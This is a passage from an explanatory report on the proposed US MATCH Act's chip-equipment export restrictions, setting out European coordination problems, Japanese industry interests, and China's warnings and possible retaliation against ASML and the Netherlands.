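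Jetten's appeal to Europe faces a practical difficulty because national governments decide on individual exports. According to Schreinemacher, some member states did not even want to discuss the American rules of 2023. A joint European position would give the Netherlands more bargaining power, but countries without a lithography industry would have to risk a quarrel with Washington over one Dutch company.

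Japan's interests differ. Nikon also makes immersion lithography machines, but the bill's rules on restricted fabs and servicing may matter more to Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment for other chipmaking steps and has many Chinese customers. Japanese companies also supply components to Chinese toolmakers, and the bill would restrict that trade too. The Japanese government already requires licences for many of the tools, so it could meet some of the American demands by refusing more licences, without changing its published control list.

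### Beijing's warnings

China's embassy in Washington responded to the bill in April by accusing the United States of "overstretching the national security concept" and coercing other countries into a technological blockade, Freifeld reported. After the committee vote, China's commerce ministry warned that American legislation would severely disrupt trade and the chip supply chain, according to The Next Web. The ministry made a similar argument in July in response to the plan to use the defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

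The charge of coercion is hard to dispute, since the bill sets allies a deadline and specifies what happens if they miss it. The warning about supply chains also has some merit, because a countrywide ban on immersion machines and restrictions on their repair would affect fabs that supply chips for ordinary electronics, some of whose customers are outside China. The sponsors can reply that Beijing disrupts the same trade by requiring fabs to buy half their new equipment domestically.

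Beijing has promised to safeguard its interests without saying how. Apart from requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, it has so far treated the Netherlands fairly gently, which OSW attributes to China's continued need for Dutch machines. If the MATCH Act stopped Chinese-owned fabs from buying immersion machines and made repairs depend on American consent, Beijing would have much less to lose by retaliating against ASML or the Netherlands.
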